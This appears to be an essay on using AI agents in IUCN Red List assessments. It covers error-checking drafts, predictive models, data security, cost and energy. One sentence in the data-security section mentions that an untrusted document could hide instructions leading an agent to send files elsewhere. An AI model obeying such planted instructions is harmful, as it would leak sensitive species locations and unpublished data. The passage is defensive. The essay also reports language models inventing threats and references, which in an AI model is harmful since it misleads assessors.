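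With 200 species and a score of 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. For a group of 50 species, such as the plants, it would be about 11 points, so the test could detect a large drop in accuracy within that group but not a modest one.

The main demand would be on the second team's time. The organisers could learn more from that time by letting the team use the agent on a random half of the species, after the agent's own runs, and recording the hours spent on each species. This would show whether the agent helps assessors, but the organisers would need more species, because only the half assessed without the agent would count towards the comparison between human teams.

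Researchers could run a cheaper test using older records. In December 2025, Weisz hoped to get access to the full history of assessments in IUCN's database. If that history includes drafts and reviewers' corrections, researchers could give an agent the uncorrected drafts and count how many of the mistakes caught by reviewers it also finds.

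## Using AI at each step of an assessment

Researchers have built software for assessors for more than twenty years, but assessors have adopted very little of it. In *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments*, Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues reviewed 98 studies from 2001 to mid-2021 that either predicted species' Red List categories or looked for traits and pressures associated with high risk. Most were never used outside research. The main exceptions were mapping tools such as GeoCAT, a website that calculates extent of occurrence and area of occupancy from a list of records. Assessors had cited it in 8,921 assessments by June 2021.

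The reasons were mostly practical. Some researchers misread the criteria. Many built models that output a category, but assessors have to supply the figures that justify the category. Other tools needed data that exist for few species, programming skills that few volunteers have, or a lot of retyping to get the results into IUCN's database. Funding could also run out, even for popular tools. Many assessors used the Freshwater Mapping Application, for example, but nobody was funding its upkeep when the review was written.

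A language model removes one of these obstacles, because an assessor can instruct it in ordinary English, but the others remain. An agent that outputs "Endangered" is no more useful than a statistical model that does the same, unless it also gives the range, the decline and the number of locations, with a source for each. Maintenance may even be harder, because AI companies often replace their models and somebody has to retest the assistant after every change.

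### Choosing which species to assess

IUCN can't reassess every species within ten years, and some need reassessing sooner. The Mount Gorongosa pygmy chameleon was Least Concern in 2014 and Endangered five years later, after rapid habitat loss. Predictive models could help assessors find such species earlier. These models use data on assessed species to relate extinction risk to features such as range size, body mass and the number of people living nearby, then estimate the risk to other species from the same features.

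*Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* reports one of the more accurate attempts. The researchers trained a model on 6,520 reptile species and used it to classify 4,369 that were unassessed or Data Deficient. It classed 27% of these as threatened, compared with 21% of the assessed species. In tests on assessed species, it predicted the exact category correctly 84% of the time and whether a species was threatened 90% of the time.

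The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that called every reptile safe would have scored 79%. The published accuracy figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 assessed reptiles:

| | Model says threatened | Model says not threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 211 threatened species | 148 | 63 |
| 789 other species | 38 | 751 |

The model misses about 30% of the threatened species, which matter most here. Its count of threatened species is much closer, at 186 compared with the true 211, because many of its mistakes cancel out. A model can therefore estimate fairly well how many reptile species are threatened and still be unreliable for any particular species.

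The same caution applies to plants. Researchers at the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, have predicted extinction risk for the world's flowering plants, and Common Dreams reported Kew's estimate that 45% of known species could be threatened. Among assessed plants, the share is 39%, according to figures in Kew's latest report, *State of the World's Plants and Fungi 2026* (Antonelli, Fry and colleagues, 2026). The two percentages are close enough to be plausible, but botanists can't use either to decide which species to assess next.

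A model would be more useful to assessors if it also predicted which criteria a species might meet. In *Modelling the probability of meeting IUCN Red List criteria to support reassessments*, Henry, Santini and colleagues (2024) built a model for each of nine criteria and subcriteria, using data on 8,695 birds. They tested the models on one bird family at a time, leaving that family out of the training data. For the rufous-bellied chachalaca, a Least Concern bird, the models indicated that it might meet criteria A and C, so an assessor could look for evidence of a decline or a small population.

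| | Threatened birds identified | Other birds correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One model for the overall category | 79% | 83% |
| Nine models, one per criterion | 84% | 68% |

The nine models catch more threatened birds but raise many more false alarms, because a bird has to pass all nine to count as safe. If each model cleared a safe bird 96% of the time, independently of the others, only 69% of safe birds would pass all nine. Across the whole dataset, the models flagged 2,467 birds that IUCN doesn't list as threatened. Some of those flags may be right, since the purpose is to find out-of-date listings, but no team could follow up all of them soon.

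The models were weakest on population decline, which is what an old assessment is most likely to have missed. The researchers suggest adding data on hunting and trapping, which their models lacked.

These models learn from published categories, so they can reproduce the habits of whoever assessed the training species. Researchers can also overstate accuracy by testing on species picked at random, since a random sample usually includes close relatives and neighbours of the training species. Cazalis and colleagues recommend training on old assessments and testing on newer ones or, where that isn't possible, holding back a whole region or group for testing. They also found that 74% of the studies they reviewed covered only land vertebrates and their close relatives, which are already the best-assessed part of the list.

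I think a more modest kind of prediction is more useful. The web platform sRedList estimates whether Data Deficient mammals, reptiles, amphibians and dragonflies now have enough data to be placed in another category. It also shows why a species ranks highly and lists recent papers about it. In one example, a user narrows the list to 21 dragonflies from two families and gets six priorities for reassessment. If the estimate is wrong, an assessor loses an afternoon, but no species ends up in the wrong category.

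### Gathering records and literature

Once assessors have chosen a species, they need evidence. In his February 2026 talk, Weisz demonstrated a dashboard that combines live citizen-science observations with scientific papers. His earlier proposal, *Research Idea IUCN Red List AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments*, suggests using carefully tested agents for different kinds of evidence, such as population trends, habitat, trade and threats. Specialists would help write the agents' instructions, which could differ between groups of species. For example, an agent might start with catch statistics for a fish and museum specimens for a sedge.

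According to Kew's report, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the largest online source of species records, holds data on more than 145 million preserved plants and fungi, about 36% of the estimated 406 million in the world's collections. Most of the 4,000 or so active collections have put few specimens online, if any. Many of the online records lack precise coordinates. Antonelli and colleagues think AI, under expert supervision, could speed up the work of extracting locations from labels.

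An agent can also find plenty of material and still reach wrong conclusions. Researchers in Honduras compared management plans and herbarium specimens as sources on the ferns and clubmosses in 36 protected areas. Of 660 species, 378 appeared in both, 216 only in the herbaria and 66 only in the plans. Some species in the plans grow only in South-East Asia. An agent that relied on the plans, which look official and are easy to read, would have missed about a third of the species and might have given an Asian fern a Central American range.

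Gaps in the records are just as easy to misread. Over four years, a team on Galiano Island in Canada searched for ten native plants that had not been recorded for more than 20 years, and found six. A dashboard would have shown a long gap for all ten, and an agent could easily have mistaken it for a decline. The agent should therefore report "no records since 1998" separately from "surveyors looked in 2015 and found none". It should also list the databases, search terms and languages it used, so that an assessor can see what still needs searching, such as sources in Portuguese.

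The problem is worst for fungi. Assessors have covered 1,302 species, about 0.6% of those known, and mycologists still have trouble defining an individual or a population. Uryu's tests showed that language models also contain less information about fungi than about vertebrates. An assistant that works well on frogs could fail badly on mushrooms, and its fluent answers would not alert the assessor to the failure.

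### Calculating range, habitat and trend

Software already does this step well without a language model. In *Accelerating and standardising IUCN Red List assessments with sRedList*, Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues describe a platform they released in October 2023, partly in response to the poor uptake of earlier tools. It requires no programming, and its results go straight into IUCN's database.

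An assessor uploads a range map to sRedList or has the platform draw one from online records. sRedList removes suspicious records, lists the countries in the range, and calculates the extent of occurrence. It then combines land-cover and elevation maps with the species' preferences to estimate how much suitable habitat there is, how fast it is shrinking, and how fragmented it is. This usually takes 5 to 15 minutes.

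The developers give the example of *Azteca xanthochroa*, a Central American ant. They started with 270 records and removed 12, including one from the Netherlands. The extent of occurrence was 929,710 km², far above any threshold. The platform's lower limit for area of occupancy, based on squares with records, was 344 km², and its upper limit, based on squares with suitable habitat, was more than 500,000 km². The lower limit is below the 500 km² threshold for Endangered, so an agent that picked it without reading the explanation might report that a widespread ant has a tiny range. Tree cover in the ant's range had fallen by 9% in ten years, well short of the 30% needed for Vulnerable, and the developers suggested Least Concern.

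Their other example, Kemp's thicket rat in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, depends much more on the user. sRedList suggested a density of 173 rats per square kilometre of habitat. The developers assumed that 60–80% of them were mature and that the rats occupied 40–60% of the habitat, which gave a population of 43,468 to 86,935. These assumptions are far too rough to support such precise figures. The rat came out as Vulnerable under B1 because its extent of occurrence was 10,354 km² and because the developers had entered by hand that its habitat was in continuing decline and that it had fewer than ten locations.

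So the platform did the geometric calculations, and people made the judgements that decided the category. The platform can't estimate declines from hunting or disease, or how severe a threat is. It doesn't check its habitat maps against independent records. Its satellite series begins in 1992, so it has to extrapolate for long-lived species. It is also less useful for marine and freshwater species than for those on land.

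A language model could help here by explaining the settings and asking the questions that sRedList leaves open. It shouldn't redo the calculations, because a model that estimates an area in prose may give a different answer each time, while a mapping program gives the same one.

More than 200 assessors had registered by the time the developers described the platform in 2024. The developers expected it to save a substantial amount of time and planned to measure the time saved later, using a survey and citations in published assessments. They also worried about upkeep, which an Italian research infrastructure supports with no fixed end date.

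### Drafting the text

sRedList exports tables of figures with short justifications, and the assessor still has to write about threats, population and conservation, and explain the category. A language model can turn a table into readable paragraphs in seconds. This could help people who know a species well but don't write easily in English. Akçakaya and colleagues name language as one of the barriers that keep people with knowledge of a species from contributing.

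The danger is that the model adds an unsupported claim. Suppose it drafts the threats section for the hypothetical forest frog and writes that "habitat loss and chytrid fungus" are causing the decline. Chytrid has devastated frogs on several continents, so the sentence looks sensible, but nobody has tested this frog for it. An assessor who is tired, or who already half suspects disease, may leave the claim in.

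Such a mistake can spread, because researchers count the threats in published assessments. Logging and other uses of wild species recently became the most often listed threat to fungi, largely because of a batch of new assessments. With so few fungi on the list, a modest number of invented threats could distort the totals. Future models trained on the Red List might also repeat the claim about related species.

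Models can also invent references with a plausible author, year and journal. Software can check whether a reference exists by looking it up in a library database, but this doesn't show whether the paper contains the claim. The safest arrangement is to give the model only the assessor's figures and documents, require it to cite a page and passage for every factual sentence, and have it leave a visible blank where there is no evidence. The assessor then has to fill the blanks, but the draft is much easier to check than a finished one.

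### Checking a draft

Checking drafts, the use that Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues favour, is also the one closest to what the exam tests. A checker could work like this:

1. The agent extracts every value in the draft, including the generation length, range, population, number of locations and rate of decline. It records the sentence each came from and leaves missing values blank.
2. A script applies the thresholds for every criterion the values allow. The language model doesn't do this arithmetic.
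3. The agent compares the result with the category and code the assessor entered. It also compares the text with the database fields for habitats, threats and countries.
4. It opens the cited sources and looks for the figures attributed to them.
5. For each discrepancy, it quotes the relevant passage of the current Guidelines.
6. It lists the discrepancies, starting with those that could change the category, and alters nothing. The assessor accepts or rejects each one and gives a reason.

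The agent needs the actual manual for this, since the model in *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* failed without it.

IUCN's database already has a calculator for the second step, but it works on the numbers in the fields and can't tell whether the paragraphs agree with them. Suppose a draft lists the forest frog as Endangered under B1ab(iii,v)+2ab(iii,v); C1, and contains four problems, all invented here:

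| In the draft | What the checker reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generation length of 4 years, though frogs first breed at two and a quarter of adults die each year | Those figures give 2 + 1/0.25 = 6 years | A2 covers 18 years, not 12, so the reduction is 31%, not 22%, and the frog is Vulnerable under A2 |
| Area of occupancy of 95 km² | On a 2 km grid, the area must be a multiple of 4; 95 may be the number of squares, which would make it 380 km² | None, since both figures fall in the Endangered band |
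| Four locations, but the text describes six clearance projects | The numbers may conflict | Criterion B gives Endangered with four locations and Vulnerable with six |
| A 22% decline under C1, worked out from forest loss | C1 needs at least an estimate, and forest loss supports only a suspicion | C1 no longer applies |

The last two problems matter most when they occur together. Without C1, the category depends on the number of locations, which the checker can't determine. Two of the six projects might be phases of one plantation, or the company might have abandoned two of them years ago. The assessor may know, or may know whom to ask. Simply changing the category to Vulnerable would hide the only difficult question in the draft.

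Other errors don't make the draft inconsistent. If surveyors counted 2,100 frogs of all ages and the assessor entered 2,100 mature individuals, the agent could catch the error only by reading the survey.

A checker can also compare drafts with each other. Suppose the same dam threatens two palm species in the same valley, but one draft lists one location and the other lists five. Each draft might look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that one. In the global amphibian assessment, a person on the central team looked for such inconsistencies. An agent could do the same for projects that can't afford to hire someone.

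### How many flags would be right

In another invented example, a project has 200 drafts, 20 of which contain an error. Its checker catches 90% of the drafts with errors and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 drafts with an error | 18 | 2 |
| 180 sound drafts | 9 | 171 |

The checker raises 27 flags, of which 18 are correct, and misses two errors. If each flag takes twenty minutes to resolve, resolving them all takes nine hours, which most reviewers would probably accept.

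The result depends heavily on how common errors are. If reviewers had already corrected most of the drafts and only four still had errors, the same checker would raise about 13 flags, and only about a quarter of them would be right. The checker is therefore more useful before human review, ideally before the assessor submits the draft. The assessor is most likely to know whether a flag is right, and the Red List Unit, which Akçakaya and colleagues describe as "small and overstretched", would receive drafts with fewer errors.

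A false-alarm rate of 5% per draft is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If the checker makes 20 separate checks on each draft, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag about 18% of sound drafts. In this example, that means 33 false alarms instead of nine. Assessors would soon start dismissing them unread. A checker that looks only for errors that could change the category or the code may do more good than one that also looks for minor errors.

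### When reviewers rely on it too much

A volunteer with 200 drafts to review and a tool that flags 27 of them will be tempted to read only those 27. Whether this does any harm depends on how good the tool is. Suppose that a reviewer who reads every draft carefully catches 70% of errors, that the reviewer and the checker miss errors independently, and that the reviewer confirms every error the checker flags. Of the 20 errors, this many would remain:

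| | Reviewer reads every draft | Reviewer reads only flagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 6 | – |
| Checker catches 90% | 0.6 | 2 |
| Checker catches 60% | 2.4 | 8 |

A reviewer who uses a weak checker and reads only the flagged drafts lets through more errors than a reviewer with no checker. Careful reading with either checker catches more errors than careful reading alone, but the gain is smaller than the one shown in the table, because errors that are hard for the agent to spot are often hard for people too.

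An exam score doesn't show which row a checker belongs in. A project could find out by planting known errors in a few dozen sound drafts and counting how many the checker catches. It should do this separately for each major group, since a tool that catches 90% of errors in drafts on mammals may catch far fewer in drafts on fungi or corals. With reviewers' agreement, it could also plant errors in their ordinary work to see whether they are still reading the unflagged drafts. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the flags would also help.

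Assessors can also misuse a checker by rerunning it until a flag they don't like disappears. Cazalis and colleagues warn that people who can adjust a tool's settings may be tempted to keep adjusting them until they get the result they expected. This is very easy with a language model, because an assessor can reword the paragraph, or delete the mention of six projects, and run the checker again. The project should therefore keep every run and show them all to the reviewer.

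### Who answers for the result

The people named on an assessment have to answer for it. If a plantation company petitions against the frog's listing, the assessors must explain why there are four locations and produce the evidence, and it isn't enough to say that an agent counted them. An agent also can't sign the conflict-of-interest declaration that IUCN requires of assessors. Akçakaya and colleagues write that the Red List's credibility depends largely on the diversity and expertise of its assessors, and they want IUCN to balance automation with expert-led workshops.

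An assessor's signature doesn't mean much if the assessor couldn't have found a mistake in the text. Someone who accepts forty paragraphs of generated text in an afternoon is formally responsible for them but hasn't really judged them. A sensible rule would let assessors use an AI system for any figure or sentence that, after looking at the source, they could defend without it.

sRedList offers a useful precedent for keeping records. It exports a report of every setting the user chose and every map and table that resulted, which the assessor can pass on to reviewers. A checking agent could produce a similar file with the model and version, the edition of the Guidelines, the flags, and the assessor's reason for accepting or rejecting each one. If somebody later discovered that one version of a model had misread a rule, IUCN could find the affected assessments and recheck only those.

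### Training new assessors

Madhavapeddy's suggestion that trainees could learn from the agents is probably the easiest to try, since a mistake in a practice exercise doesn't reach the Red List. Trainees could answer a question themselves before seeing the agent's answer and the passage it cites. They could also practise finding errors planted in drafts, which would teach them to review as well as assess.

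The model still has to be accurate, because trainees would regularly learn something false from one that makes as many mistakes as Qwen3.8 Flash. Trainees should also open the cited passage as part of the exercise.

People also need specimens and species to work on. In one project in Madagascar, Kew and local partners digitised more than 37,000 specimens, completed 780 global assessments, and trained many students and professionals. An AI tutor could have explained the criteria to those students at any hour, in French or perhaps Malagasy, but they would still have needed a botanist to teach them to tell similar palms apart.

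## Data security, cost and energy when choosing a model

An assessor who wants an AI system to check a draft must first choose between a hosted model, which runs in a company's data centre, and a local one, which is an open-weight model on the assessor's own computer. As a middle option, a university can run an open-weight model on its own server for all its staff, or on a rented machine in a data centre.

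The model that did best on the exam is a hosted one. Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest data security and sustainability as reasons to choose a different model. Data security is a very good reason for some species, but sustainability is a weaker reason than it seems.

### What is sensitive in an assessment

Exact locations are the most dangerous information in an assessor's files, because a collector who learns which cliff holds the last forty plants of a rare cactus can take them all in an afternoon. The files may also contain unpublished survey results shared by a researcher, or an email from a ranger reporting an illegal plantation, who could lose his job if the email leaked.

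An annex to IUCN's *Rules of Procedure* for 2017–2020 deals with sensitive locations. IUCN normally publishes everything, and the Red List Authority for a species has to make the case for holding data back. In general, it can do so for an Endangered or Critically Endangered species that meets four conditions:

- The species qualifies under criterion C or D, which means that its population is small.
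- It has high economic value.
- Trade threatens it.
- Its important sites are not well known, in the sense that a search engine can't find them.

The hypothetical forest frog is Endangered under C1, but nobody trades it, so IUCN would publish its sites. If collectors started paying for live frogs, and the sites were recorded only in unpublished surveys, the frog would meet all four conditions for withholding its sites. A Vulnerable orchid generally wouldn't qualify, however much collectors would pay for it.

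The fourth condition has probably become harder to apply. An agent can combine clues that no single search would turn up, drawing on dozens of papers, herbarium labels and old forum threads, so a site that was effectively secret in 2016 may no longer be.

Another annex governs who can see data before publication. The people who supplied the data, reviewers and data managers have full access. Donors and project partners can get data only after the consistency checks. Outside scientists and organisations, commercial or otherwise, have no access. Anyone who receives unpublished data from IUCN must not release it to third parties.

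IUCN wrote these rules before chatbots were in common use, and it isn't obvious how the rules apply to them. On a strict reading, an AI company is a commercial third party, and an assessor who uploads a draft has released it. But assessors already send and store drafts using commercial email and cloud services, and few people would call that a release. The important difference is what the company may do with the text. A company that processes a draft and deletes it is much like an email provider, while one that trains its next model on the draft is using the data for its own purposes. Until IUCN settles the question, an assessor should ask the people who supplied the data.

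A guide to sensitive species records by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) discusses 62 interviews with archaeologists and zoologists about how they handle sensitive data. Most wanted to keep the data from the public but share it freely with colleagues, which is extremely difficult to manage.

For published assessments, the concern is licensing rather than security. Red List data are free for non-commercial use, according to NECCA. IUCN's *Terms of Use* for its separate Red List of Ecosystems prohibit users from redistributing the data without written permission. An assessor who asks a model about a few published accounts is unlikely to breach terms like these, but a developer who copies thousands of accounts into a commercial assistant needs IUCN's agreement.

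### What leaves the computer

Encryption protects a draft on its way to a hosted model, but the company's machines have to decrypt it before the model can process it. After that, protection depends on the contract, which should state how long the company keeps the text, whether employees can read it, and whether the company can train models on it. Companies often offer business customers stronger data protection terms than people with personal accounts, so a volunteer using a personal subscription may have less protection than a colleague using the same model through a university.

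A court can also override a provider's promise to delete text. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

I think stored logs are a greater risk than training for the exact location of a species, although assessors tend to worry most about training. A log contains the coordinates in plain text, which a thief or a careless employee can copy, while a model trained on them once, among trillions of words, will rarely reproduce them. Training is harder to undo, though, because a company can delete a log but can't easily remove one document from a finished model.

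Agents make it easy to share more data than intended. A chatbot receives only what the user pastes in, while an agent with access to a folder may open any file there, and it sends the text of each file it opens to the company running the model. Someone who asks an agent to check the threats section may not realise that it has also read a spreadsheet of nest sites.

Running the model locally prevents this only if the agent's tools are local too. If a local agent searches the web for a rare cactus together with the name of a valley, the search company learns both. A document from an untrusted source could also contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to send files elsewhere. For the most sensitive species, it is safest to disconnect the computer from the internet and encrypt its disk in case someone steals it.

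It is often simpler to leave the locations out. A checker can notice that 95 km² is an impossible area of occupancy without knowing where the frog lives. The assessor can calculate the range with mapping software on her own computer and give a hosted model only the resulting figures. She can also hide a site by rounding its coordinates to a tenth of a degree, about 11 km from north to south, but she has to calculate the area of occupancy first. She also has to read the text herself, because a script that deletes coordinates will miss descriptions such as "the cliff behind the chapel".

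### Qwen3.8 Flash on a desktop

The model that ran on a Mac Studio, Apple's professional desktop, was presumably Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 as a preview of Qwen4's design. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives its size as 176 billion parameters, 51 billion of which are in a lookup table.

Memory is the main obstacle to running a model of this size. At 16 bits, the usual precision for a released model, each parameter takes two bytes, so the main model needs 250 GB, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next* estimates 262 GB with a short input and 289 GB with the longest input the model accepts, about 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These estimates seem to leave out the lookup table, which would add about 102 GB.

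Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits, all 176 billion parameters would fit in about 88 GB, which is within reach of a well-equipped desktop. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* is a version packaged for desktop software. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the task, so a smaller version than the one in the study might not get the same exam score.

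The model is fast enough to be useful because it uses only about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token it writes, and the computer has to read only those from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 12 GB per token, so a machine that can read 800 GB a second could write at most about 67 tokens a second. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the limit would be about three. Actual speeds are lower, and DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* notes that independent measurements of speed and memory use on real agent tasks are still limited.

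The model's parameters are free to download, but they come under Alibaba's own licence rather than Apache 2.0, a standard licence that most institutions' lawyers already know. *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?*, on Hugging Face, where Alibaba distributes the model, reproduces the opening of the Qwen Community License 1.0, which grants permission free of charge. DataNorth advises companies to review the new licence before building a commercial hosted assistant on the model, and the same advice applies to a charity planning a shared service for assessors.

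### What an answer costs

Companies that host models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes:

cost = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

An agent reads a lot of text because the software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts an exam question with 6,000 tokens of instructions and takes eight steps, each of which adds 4,000 tokens of search results and notes. It reads 6,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 34,000 at the eighth, for a total of 160,000 over all eight steps. Suppose it also writes 3,200 tokens.

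The abstract of the 2026 study gives no costs, so the prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written are assumptions too. At these prices, reading costs 80 cents and writing 8 cents. Many companies charge less for text that the model has already processed. With a 90% discount on the 126,000 repeated tokens, the total drops from 88 cents to about 31 cents.

The table compares this with two ways of running an open-weight model, on the assumptions that a company would host one for a twentieth of the price and that electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

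| | One answer | 101 questions, five times each |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted model | $0.31–0.88 | $158–444 |
| Open-weight model, hosted | $0.02–0.04 | $8–22 |
| Open-weight model on a local machine, electricity only | $0.003 | $1.50 |

The last row excludes the price of the computer. The price of a Mac Studio depends heavily on its memory. At an assumed $6,000, recovering the cost would take about 6,800 to 19,200 answers compared with using the leading model, and at least 136,000 compared with a hosted open-weight model. At three minutes per answer, 136,000 answers would take more than nine months of continuous running. Few conservation groups have that much work for the machine, so saving money is rarely a good reason to buy one. The calculation is different for an institution that already owns a suitable machine that is idle at night.

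The time spent correcting errors can easily be worth more than all of these. On the exam, Qwen3.8 Flash got about 15 more questions wrong per 101 than Claude Opus 5. If a person needs ten minutes to find and correct each error, the cheaper model adds two and a half hours of work. The better model would have cost $32–89 for the whole set. The Red List's scarcest resource is volunteers' time, so I would pay for the better model for drafts that aren't sensitive.

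If checking a full draft takes ten times as many tokens as an exam question, checking 200 drafts once each would cost roughly $630 to $1,760. A project that flies experts to a workshop could afford that, but a volunteer group with no budget might not.

Less demanding work may not need a leading model. The University of Cambridge advises conservationists to use the cheapest and most efficient model that performs acceptably, ideally an open-source one. Imperial College London pointed out that open models were among the top performers on the Conservation Evidence questions.

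### How much energy it uses

Energy is power multiplied by time. If a desktop computer draws 200 watts and takes three minutes per question, each answer uses 200 × 3/60 = 10 watt-hours. Running all 101 questions five times would use about 5 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 30 km.

Both inputs are assumptions, but three minutes is plausible. The agent in the cost example processes 34,000 tokens of new text and writes 3,200. At 300 tokens a second for reading and 50 for writing, that takes just under three minutes. Anyone with the machine can take a measurement instead with a cheap plug-in power meter.

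Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. The desktop figure is about 40 times higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because a typical prompt is short and gets one reply, while the agent calls the model eight times and gives it long documents. Eight median prompts would use about 2 watt-hours, and eight calls with long inputs would use more. A fair comparison would measure the energy used for the same agent task on the desktop and on Gemini.

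A data centre probably uses less energy than a desktop to run the same model. Much of the energy goes into moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor. In a data centre, one read can serve dozens of users at once, while a desktop does the same work for one person. The desktop also uses power when idle. At an idle draw of 10 watts, a machine left on all year uses about 88 kilowatt-hours, or 17 times as much as the whole exam benchmark. Making the computer also causes emissions, which matter most if someone buys it for this purpose and seldom uses it.

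A local model can still be cleaner than a hosted one, because it may be much smaller and its electricity may come from a cleaner grid. Generating 5 kilowatt-hours emits about 0.25 kg of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 g per kilowatt-hour, and 3.5 kg on a coal-heavy grid that emits 700 g. An assessor in a country with mostly hydroelectric power could reasonably prefer to run a model on a desktop computer for these reasons, especially if she already owns one.

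Checking Red List reassessments would use little energy. About 18,000 are needed every year, and if each check used as much energy as ten exam questions, the total would be 1,800 kilowatt-hours, less than many single households use in a year. Time would be a tighter limit. At half an hour per draft, the checks would take the machine 9,000 hours, more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

### Resolution 8.140

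IUCN has no general policy on AI yet, but its members asked for one in October 2025 at their congress in Abu Dhabi. According to Conservation Research Institute's *AI and conservation resolution adopted at the IUCN World Conservation Congress*, Chris Sandbrook, who directs the institute at Cambridge, was concerned to find no draft resolution on AI when he arrived. He worked with colleagues from several member organisations on an urgent motion, which was led by the Wildlife Trust of India and Exploralis, a Tunisian group. More than 30 organisations sponsored the motion, and it passed with overwhelming support as Resolution 8.140.

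The text that IUCN (2025) published acknowledges that AI can help with monitoring, modelling and detecting threats. It also names these harms:

- high consumption of energy, materials and water
- new risks to wildlife from industrial development and changes in land use
- biased or opaque algorithms
- threats to data sovereignty, meaning people's control over data about themselves and their land
- infringements of rights
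- misuse of scientific knowledge, and fraudulent material
- wider changes in society that drive biodiversity loss

Sandbrook's institute considers the last of these perhaps the most important, though it depends little on which model an assessor picks. A cheap AI system that makes it easier to find minerals or clear forest could harm wildlife more than all the electricity that conservationists' models use.

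Data sovereignty is more relevant to assessors. A herder who tells a researcher where an antelope lives may not have agreed to let a foreign company store that information. Hosting the model locally helps, but the researcher still has to ask the herder how the information may be used.

Fraud was the sponsors' main concern. In the memorandum that IUCN (2025) published with the motion, they warn that people can now fake or alter images, sounds and maps, often so well that human experts cannot detect it. Red List assessments depend on such evidence. A faked photograph could add a site to a species' range, and comparing the draft with its sources would not reveal the fake.

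The members asked for a working group to write a policy and practical guidelines on AI in conservation, and recommended a training programme. The resolution sets no rules on which models assessors can use or what they can upload, so the existing rules on unpublished data still apply.

Progress has been slow. IUCN's council approved the start of the process in April 2026 and appointed a task force to oversee it. The task force had to recommend next steps by the council's following meeting, planned for 3–5 November 2026 in Xiamen, China. Under the timetable published with the council's decisions (IUCN 2026), a citizens' assembly is due to finish by mid-2027, and a working group is to produce three drafts of the policy, with two rounds of review by members, by mid-2029. Work on the guidelines is not due to start until the second quarter of 2028.

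Wide consultation makes sense for a policy on Indigenous peoples' rights and AI's effects on society, but assessors need to know before 2029 whether they may upload a draft. The Red List Unit could issue a page of interim advice on which kinds of data must stay off hosted models and what a contract must guarantee for the rest.

IUCN could also run a model itself. It aims to finish upgrading its assessment database in 2026. If it later added an open-weight checker to its own servers, drafts wouldn't have to leave its systems, and volunteers wouldn't need a $6,000 computer.

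### Matching the model to the task

The assessors remain responsible for the result whichever model they use. These choices follow from the rules and estimates above and are not IUCN policy.

| Task | Sensitivity of the data | Accuracy needed | Suitable hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising for the exam with invented questions | None | High, because trainees may not notice errors | Leading hosted model |
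| Finding passages in published papers | Low | Moderate, if a person opens each source | Cheapest model that does the job, hosted or local |
| Checking an unpublished draft on a species that nobody collects | Medium | High | Leading hosted model, if the data providers agree and the contract rules out training; otherwise local, with five runs per check |
| Checking a draft on a species that collectors want | High | High | Local and offline, or hosted after a person has removed every location |
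| Extracting sites from field notes on such a species | Very high | Very high; a person checks every record | Local and offline |
| Calculating range from exact sites | Same as the sites | Exact | Mapping software on the assessor's own computer, with no language model |
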